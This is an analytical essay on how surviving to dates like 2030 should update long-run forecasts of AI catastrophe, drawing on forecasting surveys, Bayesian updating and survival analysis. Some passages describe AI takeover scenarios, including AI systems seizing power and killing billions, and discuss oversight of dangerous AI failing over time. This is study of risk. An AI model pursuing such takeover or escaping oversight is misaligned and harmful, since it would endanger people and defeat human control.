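# What short-term survival forecasts can show about long-run estimates of catastrophic risk

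## What a survival forecast and a long-run risk estimate each claim

A survival forecast is a yes-or-no prediction that humanity, or some stated part of it, will still exist on a fixed date. For example, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) bet that AI will not end the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will, took the other side.

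A long-run risk estimate gives the probability of some disaster over a much longer period. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, the median AI expert put a 3% probability on AI causing human extinction by 2100. If people are still around on 1 January 2030, Caplan wins the bet. How that outcome should affect the 3% estimate depends partly on how much of the 3% applied to the years before 2030, and partly on whether the bet and the estimate concern the same event.

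### Degrees of belief and how evidence moves them

The 3% is a degree of belief. The twenty-first century will happen only once, so nobody can count how often it ends in extinction. An expert who gives 3% is about as confident of extinction as of drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 3 red balls and 97 white ones. One outcome cannot show such a number to be right or wrong unless the number was 0% or 100%. If one forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and another gives it 70%, a single wet day is only weak evidence that the second is the better forecaster. It takes many days of forecasts to find out whose probabilities roughly match how often it rains.

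Every forecasting question needs a resolution, which is a yes-or-no decision on the outcome under criteria fixed in advance. Long-run questions usually concern cumulative risk, which is the probability that the event happens by a given date. Cumulative risk cannot fall as the date moves further out, because a disaster that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2100.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a degree of belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

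odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the car's battery is failing, which is odds of 1:4. A sound battery always starts the car, and a failing one starts it half the time. If the car starts, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 1, so the odds of a failing battery drop to 1:8 and the probability drops to about 11%. If a failing battery would start the car 95% of the time, the same start would lower the probability only to about 19%. Surviving past a given date is the same kind of evidence, and its strength depends on how probable survival was according to the person who feared catastrophe.

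Researchers most often compare forecasters after the fact using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by stating what they really think. Someone who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they say so, 0.25 if they say 90%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

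### The 2022 tournament

The 3% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, many of them specialists in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one purpose was to collect forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 from the same people, so that researchers could later measure whether people who are accurate at one range also tend to be accurate at another.

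Participants moved through four stages, refining their own forecasts and their written reasons in teams. The organisers paid prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy. They could not wait for outcomes after 2030, so for those dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and the organisers rewarded the closest predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion.

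The organisers asked about two events. A catastrophe was the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction was a fall of the human population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the institute give these medians for the probability that AI causes each event by the year shown:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
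| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022. The forecasts are still a good running example because each group made forecasts for three dates and two levels of disaster severity.

The expert rows rest on only 30 AI experts for catastrophe and 29 for extinction. The smallest figures deserve the least trust. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. The institute had found that members of the public who gave their extinction estimates as odds ("1 in so many")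 gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than those who used percentages. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect was weaker among tournament participants, who had thought about the topic before or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could account for the 200-fold gap between 0.0001% and 0.02%.

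A survival forecast covers every cause of death, whereas the table covers only AI. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Superforecasters also put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2030 at 0.01%, which is equivalent to a survival forecast of 99.99%.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel of experts using the same 10% threshold, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the results. The experts answered once assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and again assuming rapid progress. Their median probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 were 0.08%, 1% and 2% in the slow case, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid case.

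These medians can't be read as an update of the 2022 table, because a forecaster's overall probability is an average of their answers for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is, and the medians come without the weights. The time left before 2030 also shrank by more than three and a half years between the two surveys. That change hardly matters for 2100, and both 2026 figures for that date are below the 2022 figure of 12%. Experts may have become somewhat less worried about the risk by 2100, or the institute may have surveyed a less worried set of experts.

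### What counts as the event

Much of the variation between published risk estimates comes from differences in how the event is defined. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same panel's medians for the death of a tenth of humanity by that year were 1% and 5%.

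Estimates of "catastrophic" risk can differ in the same way. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of the opinions of 272 AI experts, applies the word to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". On that definition, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The tournament's figure was 0.35% by 2030, but its threshold is around 800 million deaths, while a million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity. The roughly thirtyfold gap between the two figures therefore doesn't by itself show that experts had become more alarmed.

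The definition also affects who could resolve the question, and when. If 10% of humans died, the survivors could in principle count the deaths. Establishing the cause would be harder. If a faulty AI warning system set off a nuclear war, people might disagree for years over whether AI had caused the deaths. Some respondents to the 2026 survey found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI, because they thought it was becoming involved in every way one could happen.

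Extinction at the 5,000 threshold is easy to resolve as "no", because any large town has more survivors than that. A "yes" would leave at most a few thousand people, who would have no means of knowing how many others there were. The threshold is also hard to reach. Hadshar records that participants who gave low estimates argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. This argument makes extinction less likely but barely changes the risk of 800 million deaths. For 2100, the AI experts' median for catastrophe is four times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' is between five and six times theirs.

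An existential catastrophe is harder to define than either. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". That includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive with no prospect of regaining what they lost. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120. His estimate is consistent with the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100, because it covers a broader event and a longer period.

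The Forecasting Research Institute tried to turn this idea into a question with usable criteria. In the spring of 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines existential catastrophe for that project as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that either world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or the human population stays below 1 million, in either case continuously for at least a million years, starting before 2100. By the end of the project, the median probability given for such a catastrophe from AI was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the skeptical group.

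Suppose that a war in 2060 leaves half a million people alive, and the population is still half a million in 2100. Nobody could tell then whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. If the population climbs back above a million in the year 3000, the answer is no. If it doesn't, the question stays open for roughly another million years. A claim that a collapse is permanent covers all the time that follows, or in this case a very long stretch of it, so no near-term observation can confirm it. Ruling it out is much easier, because if billions of people are living in a large economy at the end of 2099, no collapse that began before 2100 is under way and the question resolves as no.

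Ord's broader definition is even harder to check, because a rich and crowded world in 2100 might already have lost its potential, for instance if a regime that no one can ever remove had taken hold. In a forum exchange in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Josh Rosenberg, first author of the project's report, explained that the institute's researchers had wanted to stay closer to Ord but could not find satisfying resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of long-term potential. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the narrower wording covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. In most of the takeovers he had in mind, the economy would grow very fast and the AI systems, or whoever controlled them, would keep some people alive. Rosenberg granted that a better wording should address who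 controls resources and power, but added that the project's worried advisers had thought extinction and collapse covered enough of what concerned them.

One way round the problem is to define the catastrophe by what people could reasonably expect at the time. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) distinguishes *ex post* definitions, which depend on how the future actually goes, from *ex ante* ones, which depend on a loss of expected value or of potential at the moment of the event. An *ex ante* catastrophe can have a date, but resolving the question then requires a judgement about probabilities, and two judges with different views of the future could disagree about whether the same ruined world had lost its prospects.

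"Humans are alive" is about as easy to resolve as a question can be, and it is correspondingly weak. Here is how four imagined outcomes would count under the different definitions, taking the third from Greenblatt's worries and the fourth from a milder version of them:

| Outcome | Humans alive? | Over 10% dead within five years? | Fewer than 5,000 left? | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse? | Potential destroyed? |
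|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 15% of people in two years and society recovers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A sudden disaster leaves 3,000 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI systems seize power and kill two billion people within a year; the rest live on in a growing economy | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems gain lasting control of nearly all resources without mass killing | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, though some would dispute it |

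As the second column shows, a survival forecast would be true in all four worlds, including one the tournament's organisers would have had to record as extinction.

The 2017 bet has this feature by design. Under its terms, the world has not ended if any "biological humans" are still on the surface of the Earth. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) calls that clause the central term of the original bet. Yudkowsky, who wrote the terms, explains in the full text Caplan published that he cares about whether an AI outside human control will divert the vast resources of the wider universe to worthless ends. He still accepted that he would lose if people were walking about on 1 January 2030, even if an AI had taken everything else by then.

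## How a long-run estimate is spread over the years

Two people can agree on what counts as a catastrophe and how likely one is by 2100, but disagree about when it would come. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. An expert who placed all of that risk after 2050 would still say 12% if 2030 arrived without a catastrophe, while one who placed most of it before 2030 would by then have removed most of it from their estimate. A single forecaster's estimates for different dates are therefore enough to show how much reaching 2030 safely should change their estimate for 2100.

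### Hazard rates and survival functions

The hazard rate for a given year is the probability that the event happens in that year if it has not happened before. It is easy to confuse with the share of the total risk that falls in that year. Few newborns will die at 103, because few will live that long, but anyone who does reach 103 has a high risk of dying that year.

The survival function S(t) is the probability of reaching time t without the event, so the cumulative risk up to t is 1 − S(t). To compute it from the hazard rate, divide the time into short steps and multiply together the probabilities of getting through each one. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on modelling the risk of falls, gives the result as the steps shrink towards zero:

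S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Here h(u) is the hazard rate at time u. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the integral is h × t, so h = −ln S(t) / t.

For the experts' 12%, S is 0.88 over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The constant hazard rate is therefore −ln(0.88)/78, or about 0.16% a year. At that rate, the risk over the eight years to 2030 would be about 1.3%. The experts' median for 2030 was 0.35%, roughly a quarter of that, so they put more of the risk in later years than a constant rate would.

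The probability of surviving to 2100, given survival to 2030, is S(2100) divided by S(2030). Under the constant hazard rate, reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would lower the 12% risk to 10.8%. With the experts' own 0.35% for 2030, it would lower the risk only to 11.7%. By the same calculation, if Caplan wins his bet and nobody learns anything except that AI has not wiped out humanity by 2030, the median expert's 3% estimate for extinction should fall only to 2.98%.

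The figure falls to 10.8% because fewer years are left before 2100, not because the world has become safer. Under a constant hazard rate, the chance of getting through the next ten years is the same however many years have already passed. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes in its background on survival analysis that only a constant hazard rate has this "memoryless" property.

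Applied between two dates, the same formula gives the average hazard rate for the years in between. That makes it possible to compare the tournament with the institute's 2026 panel, which also gave estimates with no scenario attached. They appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article: the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the superforecasters' were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. These are the implied annual rates:

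| Group and survey | Survey date to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

The 2026 experts' estimates imply a risk that is close to constant from year to year. About 6% of their total risk to 2100 falls before 2030, compared with 3% for the tournament's experts, who had nearly twice as many years left before 2030. The superforecasters' rates after 2030 are nearly the same in both surveys. Their rate before 2030 is far higher in the later survey, though still tiny.

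These are different panels, and even within one panel, a row of medians may not match any one person's view. Suppose three forecasters give 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% for 2030 and, in the same order, 20%, 1% and 5% for 2100. The medians are 0.5% and 5%, so a tenth of the median risk falls before 2030. The three forecasters' own shares are a two-hundredth, a half and two-fifths. None of them holds the view that the medians suggest, and the "median expert" who goes from 12% to 11.7% may not match any real person either.

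Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, ran into this difficulty with the tournament's forecasts for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. The experts' medians for engineered pathogens imply an annual risk of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% after that. Clancy wanted to know whether forecasters expected a "time of perils", in which the hazard rate steps up once small groups can build dangerous viruses, and these estimates fit that pattern. But he called them weak evidence because most of the changes were much smaller than the standard deviation of the medians and there were only 14 biosecurity experts.

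### Similar totals, different dates

In the 2023 project that brought together people who disagreed about AI, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a halving of the human population, or human well-being below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years. The median probability of at least one of these outcomes was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. The two groups were much further apart on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

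The agreement is partly due to the wording, because the thousand-year question covers milder events as well as a longer period. But timing clearly contributes too. The researchers also asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

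Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. The skeptics therefore seem to have expected a gap of centuries between AI that can do almost all mental work and AI that runs the world. Some of them argued that an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The dates are for displacement, which not every participant would have seen as bad, and one commenter on the project's summary asked whether the question covered people who choose to defer to AI advisers that represent their interests.

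If the skeptics' 30% risk is spread evenly over the thousand years, it amounts to a hazard rate of about 0.036% a year, or a 2.7% risk by 2100. If no catastrophe happened by then, a skeptic with that view would still put the risk over the remaining years at 28%. Without changing any assumptions, the skeptic would then be more worried than a concerned participant who had placed 30 of the 40 percentage points before 2100. That participant's remaining risk would be about 14%, because 10 points would be left out of the 70 still possible.

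### When the danger depends on an invention

A smooth hazard rate is a poor model for many people's fears about AI. They think the risk from present systems is small but will jump when someone builds a much more powerful one. Their estimates combine the probability that such a system arrives by a given date with the probability of catastrophe if it does.

Imagine a forecaster who is certain that powerful AI will arrive eventually and puts a 50% chance on its arriving by 2040. If it arrives, she thinks, there is a 90% chance of catastrophe, which would follow at once. A powerful AI that doesn't cause a catastrophe straight away never will. Her estimate of the eventual risk is therefore 90%. In 2040 she will find herself in one of three situations, if she is there to find anything:

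| By 2040 | Probability beforehand | Eventual risk, given this |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI has arrived and caused a catastrophe | 45% | 100% |
| Powerful AI has arrived and caused none | 5% | 0% |
| Powerful AI has not arrived | 50% | 90% |

Suppose she learns only that there has been no catastrophe. That leaves 55 of the original 100 percentage points, and in 50 of them the danger is still to come. Her new estimate is 50/55 × 90%, or about 82%. If she also learns that nobody has built powerful AI, her estimate returns to 90%. It had fallen to 82% only because the AI might already have arrived and turned out to be harmless, which she can now rule out.

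Her possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, also average out to her original 90%, since she had a 45% chance of ending up at 100% and a 55% chance of ending up at 82%. Any forecaster whose possible future estimates do not average out to the present one has made a mistake.

The 90% here is conditional on the system being built. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the same kind of claim. It gives no date, so years in which nobody builds the system don't test it. This makes the claim hard to refute for now, but building the system without harm would refute it, and evidence from weaker systems could lower the 90% before then.

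Most published estimates have an end date, which affects how the probability is spread over the years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI comes before 2100, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

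Multiplying by the 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. If 2050 arrives without AGI, someone with these figures should lower their probability of AGI by 2100 from 80% to 67%, since 40 of the remaining 60 percentage points fall between 2050 and 2100. If that person thinks AGI would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe, their estimate of the risk by 2100 falls from 8% to 6.7%, while the 10% conditional on AGI stays the same.

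The median expert gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the chance by 2030 must be lower still. This suggests that the expert would attribute humanity's survival to 2030 mostly to AGI not having arrived.

A rough check using the experts' answers for slow and rapid progress suggests that learning how fast AI has progressed would change a long-run estimate more than survival alone would. If the 2026 medians were one person's answers, surviving to 2030 would lower that person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 4.7%. Surviving and also learning that progress had been slow would lower it to 1.9%, while surviving and learning that progress had been rapid would raise it to 9.1%.

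People may not agree on whether powerful AI has arrived. According to Insider.gr, when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era. Anyone who had expected AGI to bring disaster at once had reason to feel relieved if they accepted that, but not if they thought Astra fell well short of AGI.

### Changes of mind that a forecaster can predict

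A good Bayesian can sometimes predict which way new evidence will move an estimate, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in a 2023 essay. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you can be 99% sure that your confidence is about to rise. The expected change must still be zero, so the unlikely large fall has to balance the likely small rise.

You would usually expect your estimates to move towards what you already believe. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should, on the whole, expect to become less worried over time. Carlsmith gives an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. In the example, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you,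 so your risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will travel that mile, see no sign, and raise your estimate to 10%, even though you still think you'll probably live.

Many moderate views about AI resemble this. A forecaster who thinks powerful AI is likely to arrive, and probably survivable, should expect to grow more worried as it gets closer and less worried once it has arrived and done no harm. So their estimate of the risk of catastrophe can reasonably rise during years in which nothing terrible happens.

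A forecaster should give no more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will grow *x*-fold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% must give at most a one in ten chance of their estimate ever reaching 10%, because a larger chance would by itself push today's estimate above 1%. Carlsmith applied this reasoning to himself. In 2021 he had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implies a risk of only about 8% if the AI is built. He realised that, faced with such systems, he would be far more scared than an 8% risk warrants, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He attributes the change to a bad original number, which is a fair reading because he saw the problem without any surprising event.

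Carlsmith also criticises worried people who would count alarming behaviour in today's AI systems as evidence of danger but won't count its absence as evidence of safety. He argues that the absence has to count at least a little, unless the danger gives no warning, in which case the alarming behaviour isn't evidence either. He thinks some of the risk may be like that, with things looking fairly fine until shortly before they go wrong, but that there will be clues about much of it.

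### Postponed dates

When a predicted date passes and the forecaster announces a later one, the change sometimes follows from the original forecast, even if it looks like an excuse. The 2026 experts' figures for AGI, including a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100, give a median arrival date in the late 2050s. If 2050 comes without AGI, the same figures put the new median around 2080, a postponement of more than twenty years that a forecaster could have calculated in 2026.

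However, this postponement lowers the probability of AGI by 2100 from 80% to 67%. Endless postponement involves no such reduction. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of arrival within ten years and repeats that figure every decade, the forecasts imply a 10% probability of one decade without AGI and a 0.1% probability of three in a row. Repeating "50% within ten years" is easier to defend, because a constant hazard rate implies the same figure each decade. But five decades without AGI would have a probability of about 3% at that rate, so the obvious conclusion would be that the rate was lower all along.

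The dates in recent AI forecasts have moved both earlier and later, so they do not fit the pattern of endless postponement. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. At the end of that year, the group's model put the main milestones about three years later. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, now said "around 2030". In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported a shift to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

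The group's November forecast is earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to outperform the best teams of human AI researchers sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, the probability of the AI-driven acceleration they inferred from this estimate was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. A large revision is the right response to an observation they had rated very improbable, though the observation also shows that their model was off.

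Not everyone has moved as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary from the same month, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against any plan that fails if the date turns out to be later. But moves in the same direction are common. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, so a change in who responds can't create a false trend. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, several moved them later in 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The comparison loosely treats different definitions of AGI as the same, so the individual dates are less reliable than the direction of movement.

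Larger surveys also show forecast dates moving closer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers, gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. The later survey also asked about automating every occupation, and the date for that was 2098. The two questions sound almost equivalent, so the 56-year gap suggests that these dates depend heavily on wording. Wording affects the trend less, because the trend compares answers to the same question.

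Earlier dates shift risk into earlier years even if the conditional risk stays the same. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, the danger will begin well before Caplan's bet ends, and they will learn much more from a safe 2030 than the median expert will. If companies or governments slow development down, the condition in their forecast isn't met, and a safe 2030 is only weak evidence about how dangerous the AI would have been. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

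### Why humanity survived

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, classifies the ways humanity could survive AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research needed to make AI that powerful. If AI does become that powerful, people may survive through alignment, where its goals keep it from destroying them, or through oversight, where they can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy them.

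They estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each of these four fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. The inputs are guesses, and the spread of results mostly shows how much the estimate depends on them.

The same calculation shows how a forecaster's risk estimate can rise during years without a catastrophe. The person at 6.25% would move to 12.5% if it became clear that no technical barrier exists, to 25% if attempts at a ban then collapsed, and to 50% if alignment also failed. The estimate would then have risen eightfold without anyone having died. The chance of all three failures was one in eight, which is the most that Carlsmith's rule allows for an eightfold rise.

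The implications of surviving to a given date depend on what has been protecting people. If a permanent scientific barrier prevents powerful AI, the danger was never real, but a temporary barrier only delays it. A ban protects people for as long as countries keep to it. If powerful AI arrives and does no harm because it is lastingly aligned, a forecaster would be right to feel relieved. If oversight is what prevents the harm, people would still face a risk every year that the controls fail and the systems destroy them.

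Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could hold for the few thousand years they consider, since small risks add up unless they are perfectly correlated. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives a risk of about 95% over 3,000 years, though a century could easily pass without a catastrophe. Optimists can reply that AI will also help to make AI safer, so the rate should fall. If it started at 0.1% and halved every twenty years, the total risk over all future time would be less than 3%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that new abilities would sometimes develop faster than the controls on them. Enough of those dangerous periods could still add up to a high risk, and a century without a catastrophe would be consistent with either view.

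## How much survival to a date can refute

Reaching 2030 safely would lower the median expert's own estimate of the risk by 2100 only slightly. It might still be a reason to trust the superforecasters instead of the experts. The strength of that reason depends on how probable each group thought survival to 2030 was.

### Two forecasters and one survived date

Let F₁(t) be the cumulative risk up to time t according to one forecaster, and F₂(t) the cumulative risk according to a rival. They gave survival the probabilities 1 − F₁(t) and 1 − F₂(t). If t arrives without the event, the likelihood ratio between them is therefore:

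(1 − F₁(t)) / (1 − F₂(t))

An observer multiplies the odds on the first forecaster by this number. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters are equally likely to have the right figures for an AI catastrophe. Each row shows where the observer ends up if there has been no such catastrophe by the end of that year:

| Year reached | Experts' risk | Superforecasters' risk | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the experts are right |
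|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.997 | 49.9% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 0.957 | 48.9% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 0.899 | 47.3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', but the corresponding chances of survival, 99.65% and 99.99%, are nearly the same. The observer also can't add together the evidence from each row, because surviving to 2100 already includes surviving to 2030 and 2050.

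Survival is not much more informative when the estimates are further apart. In the 2023 project, the concerned group gave a 20% risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the skeptics gave 0.12%. An observer who started at even odds between the two groups would still put 44% on the concerned group if 2100 arrived without such a catastrophe. Hadshar lists two estimates for 2120 that are 20,000-fold apart, Ord's 10% and Fodor's 0.0005%. These aren't quite about the same event, but even if they were, an observer who started at even odds would still put 47% on Ord's estimate after surviving to 2120.

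The ratio can't fall below 1 − F₁(t), its value when the rival was certain of survival. A forecaster can therefore lose credibility only in proportion to the risk they placed before the date. Against a rival who saw practically no risk, the results are:

| Risk the forecaster gave by the date | Observer's probability for that forecaster, down from 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
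| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Survival to the end of 2030 would be strong evidence against a forecast of a 90% chance of catastrophe by then. It would be almost no evidence against a forecast of 90% by 2100 but only 1% by 2030. If two people agree on the risk up to 2030, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so survival to that date favors neither of them, however much they disagree about the rest of the century.

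A catastrophe would be far more informative than its absence. If AI killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the likelihood ratio would be 35 to 1 in the experts' favour, and a surviving observer's confidence in the experts would rise from 50% to 97%. That observer had given such a catastrophe a probability of only 0.18%, the average of the two groups' figures, so the expected change in confidence is still zero.

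These calculations treat survival like any other evidence. Several authors think that survivors who reason this way are subject to a selection bias, but Thomas (2024) rejects this claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*.

### Counting years without the event

Statisticians can also test an estimate of the risk without a rival forecaster. If the annual risk is a constant p, the probability of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. By a common convention, they exclude at the 95% level any p for which this probability is below 5%. The highest annual risk still allowed is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

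Four years without a catastrophe, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, would exclude only annual risks above about 53%. They would not exclude an annual risk of 50%, which leaves a one in sixteen chance of getting through all four years. The experts' estimate of 12% by 2100 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.16% a year, and excluding that would take about 1,800 years without a catastrophe.

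For long runs there is a shortcut. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients. Below that, it is too crude:

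| Years without the event | Highest annual risk not excluded | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 81 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,830 | 0.16% | 0.16% |

No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity in the 81 years since 1945. That record doesn't rule out an annual risk of 3.6%, which would make such a war more than 90% likely by 2100. Adding earlier years helps only if the danger already existed then. Humanity's long survival is therefore much stronger evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes than about the risk from machines that nobody has built yet.

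An upper limit is also a poor guide to what anyone should believe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays. About 0.15% of patients had reacted badly to the old agent, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one did. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. But few doctors would have thought a risk that high at all likely beforehand. Winkler and colleagues instead started from an average risk equal to the old agent's, with a 95% chance that the true risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their average was 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%.

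A prior is a probability distribution that describes belief before seeing the data. Some statisticians try to keep opinion out of it by choosing a "noninformative" prior, but Winkler and colleagues show that different noninformative priors give very different answers when the event has never happened. A uniform prior, which treats every risk between 0% and 100% as equally likely, gives an average risk of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without the event. After four years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the fifth year would be 17%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 10%. Neither is a sensible forecast, since both priors start with an average risk of 50% a year.

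If a forecaster's prior is as informative as having seen one catastrophe in 610 years, it averages 0.164% a year. Four more years without a catastrophe lower that to one in 614, or 0.163%. Nearly all of the final estimate comes from the forecaster's initial reasons.

### What the Moon's survival excludes

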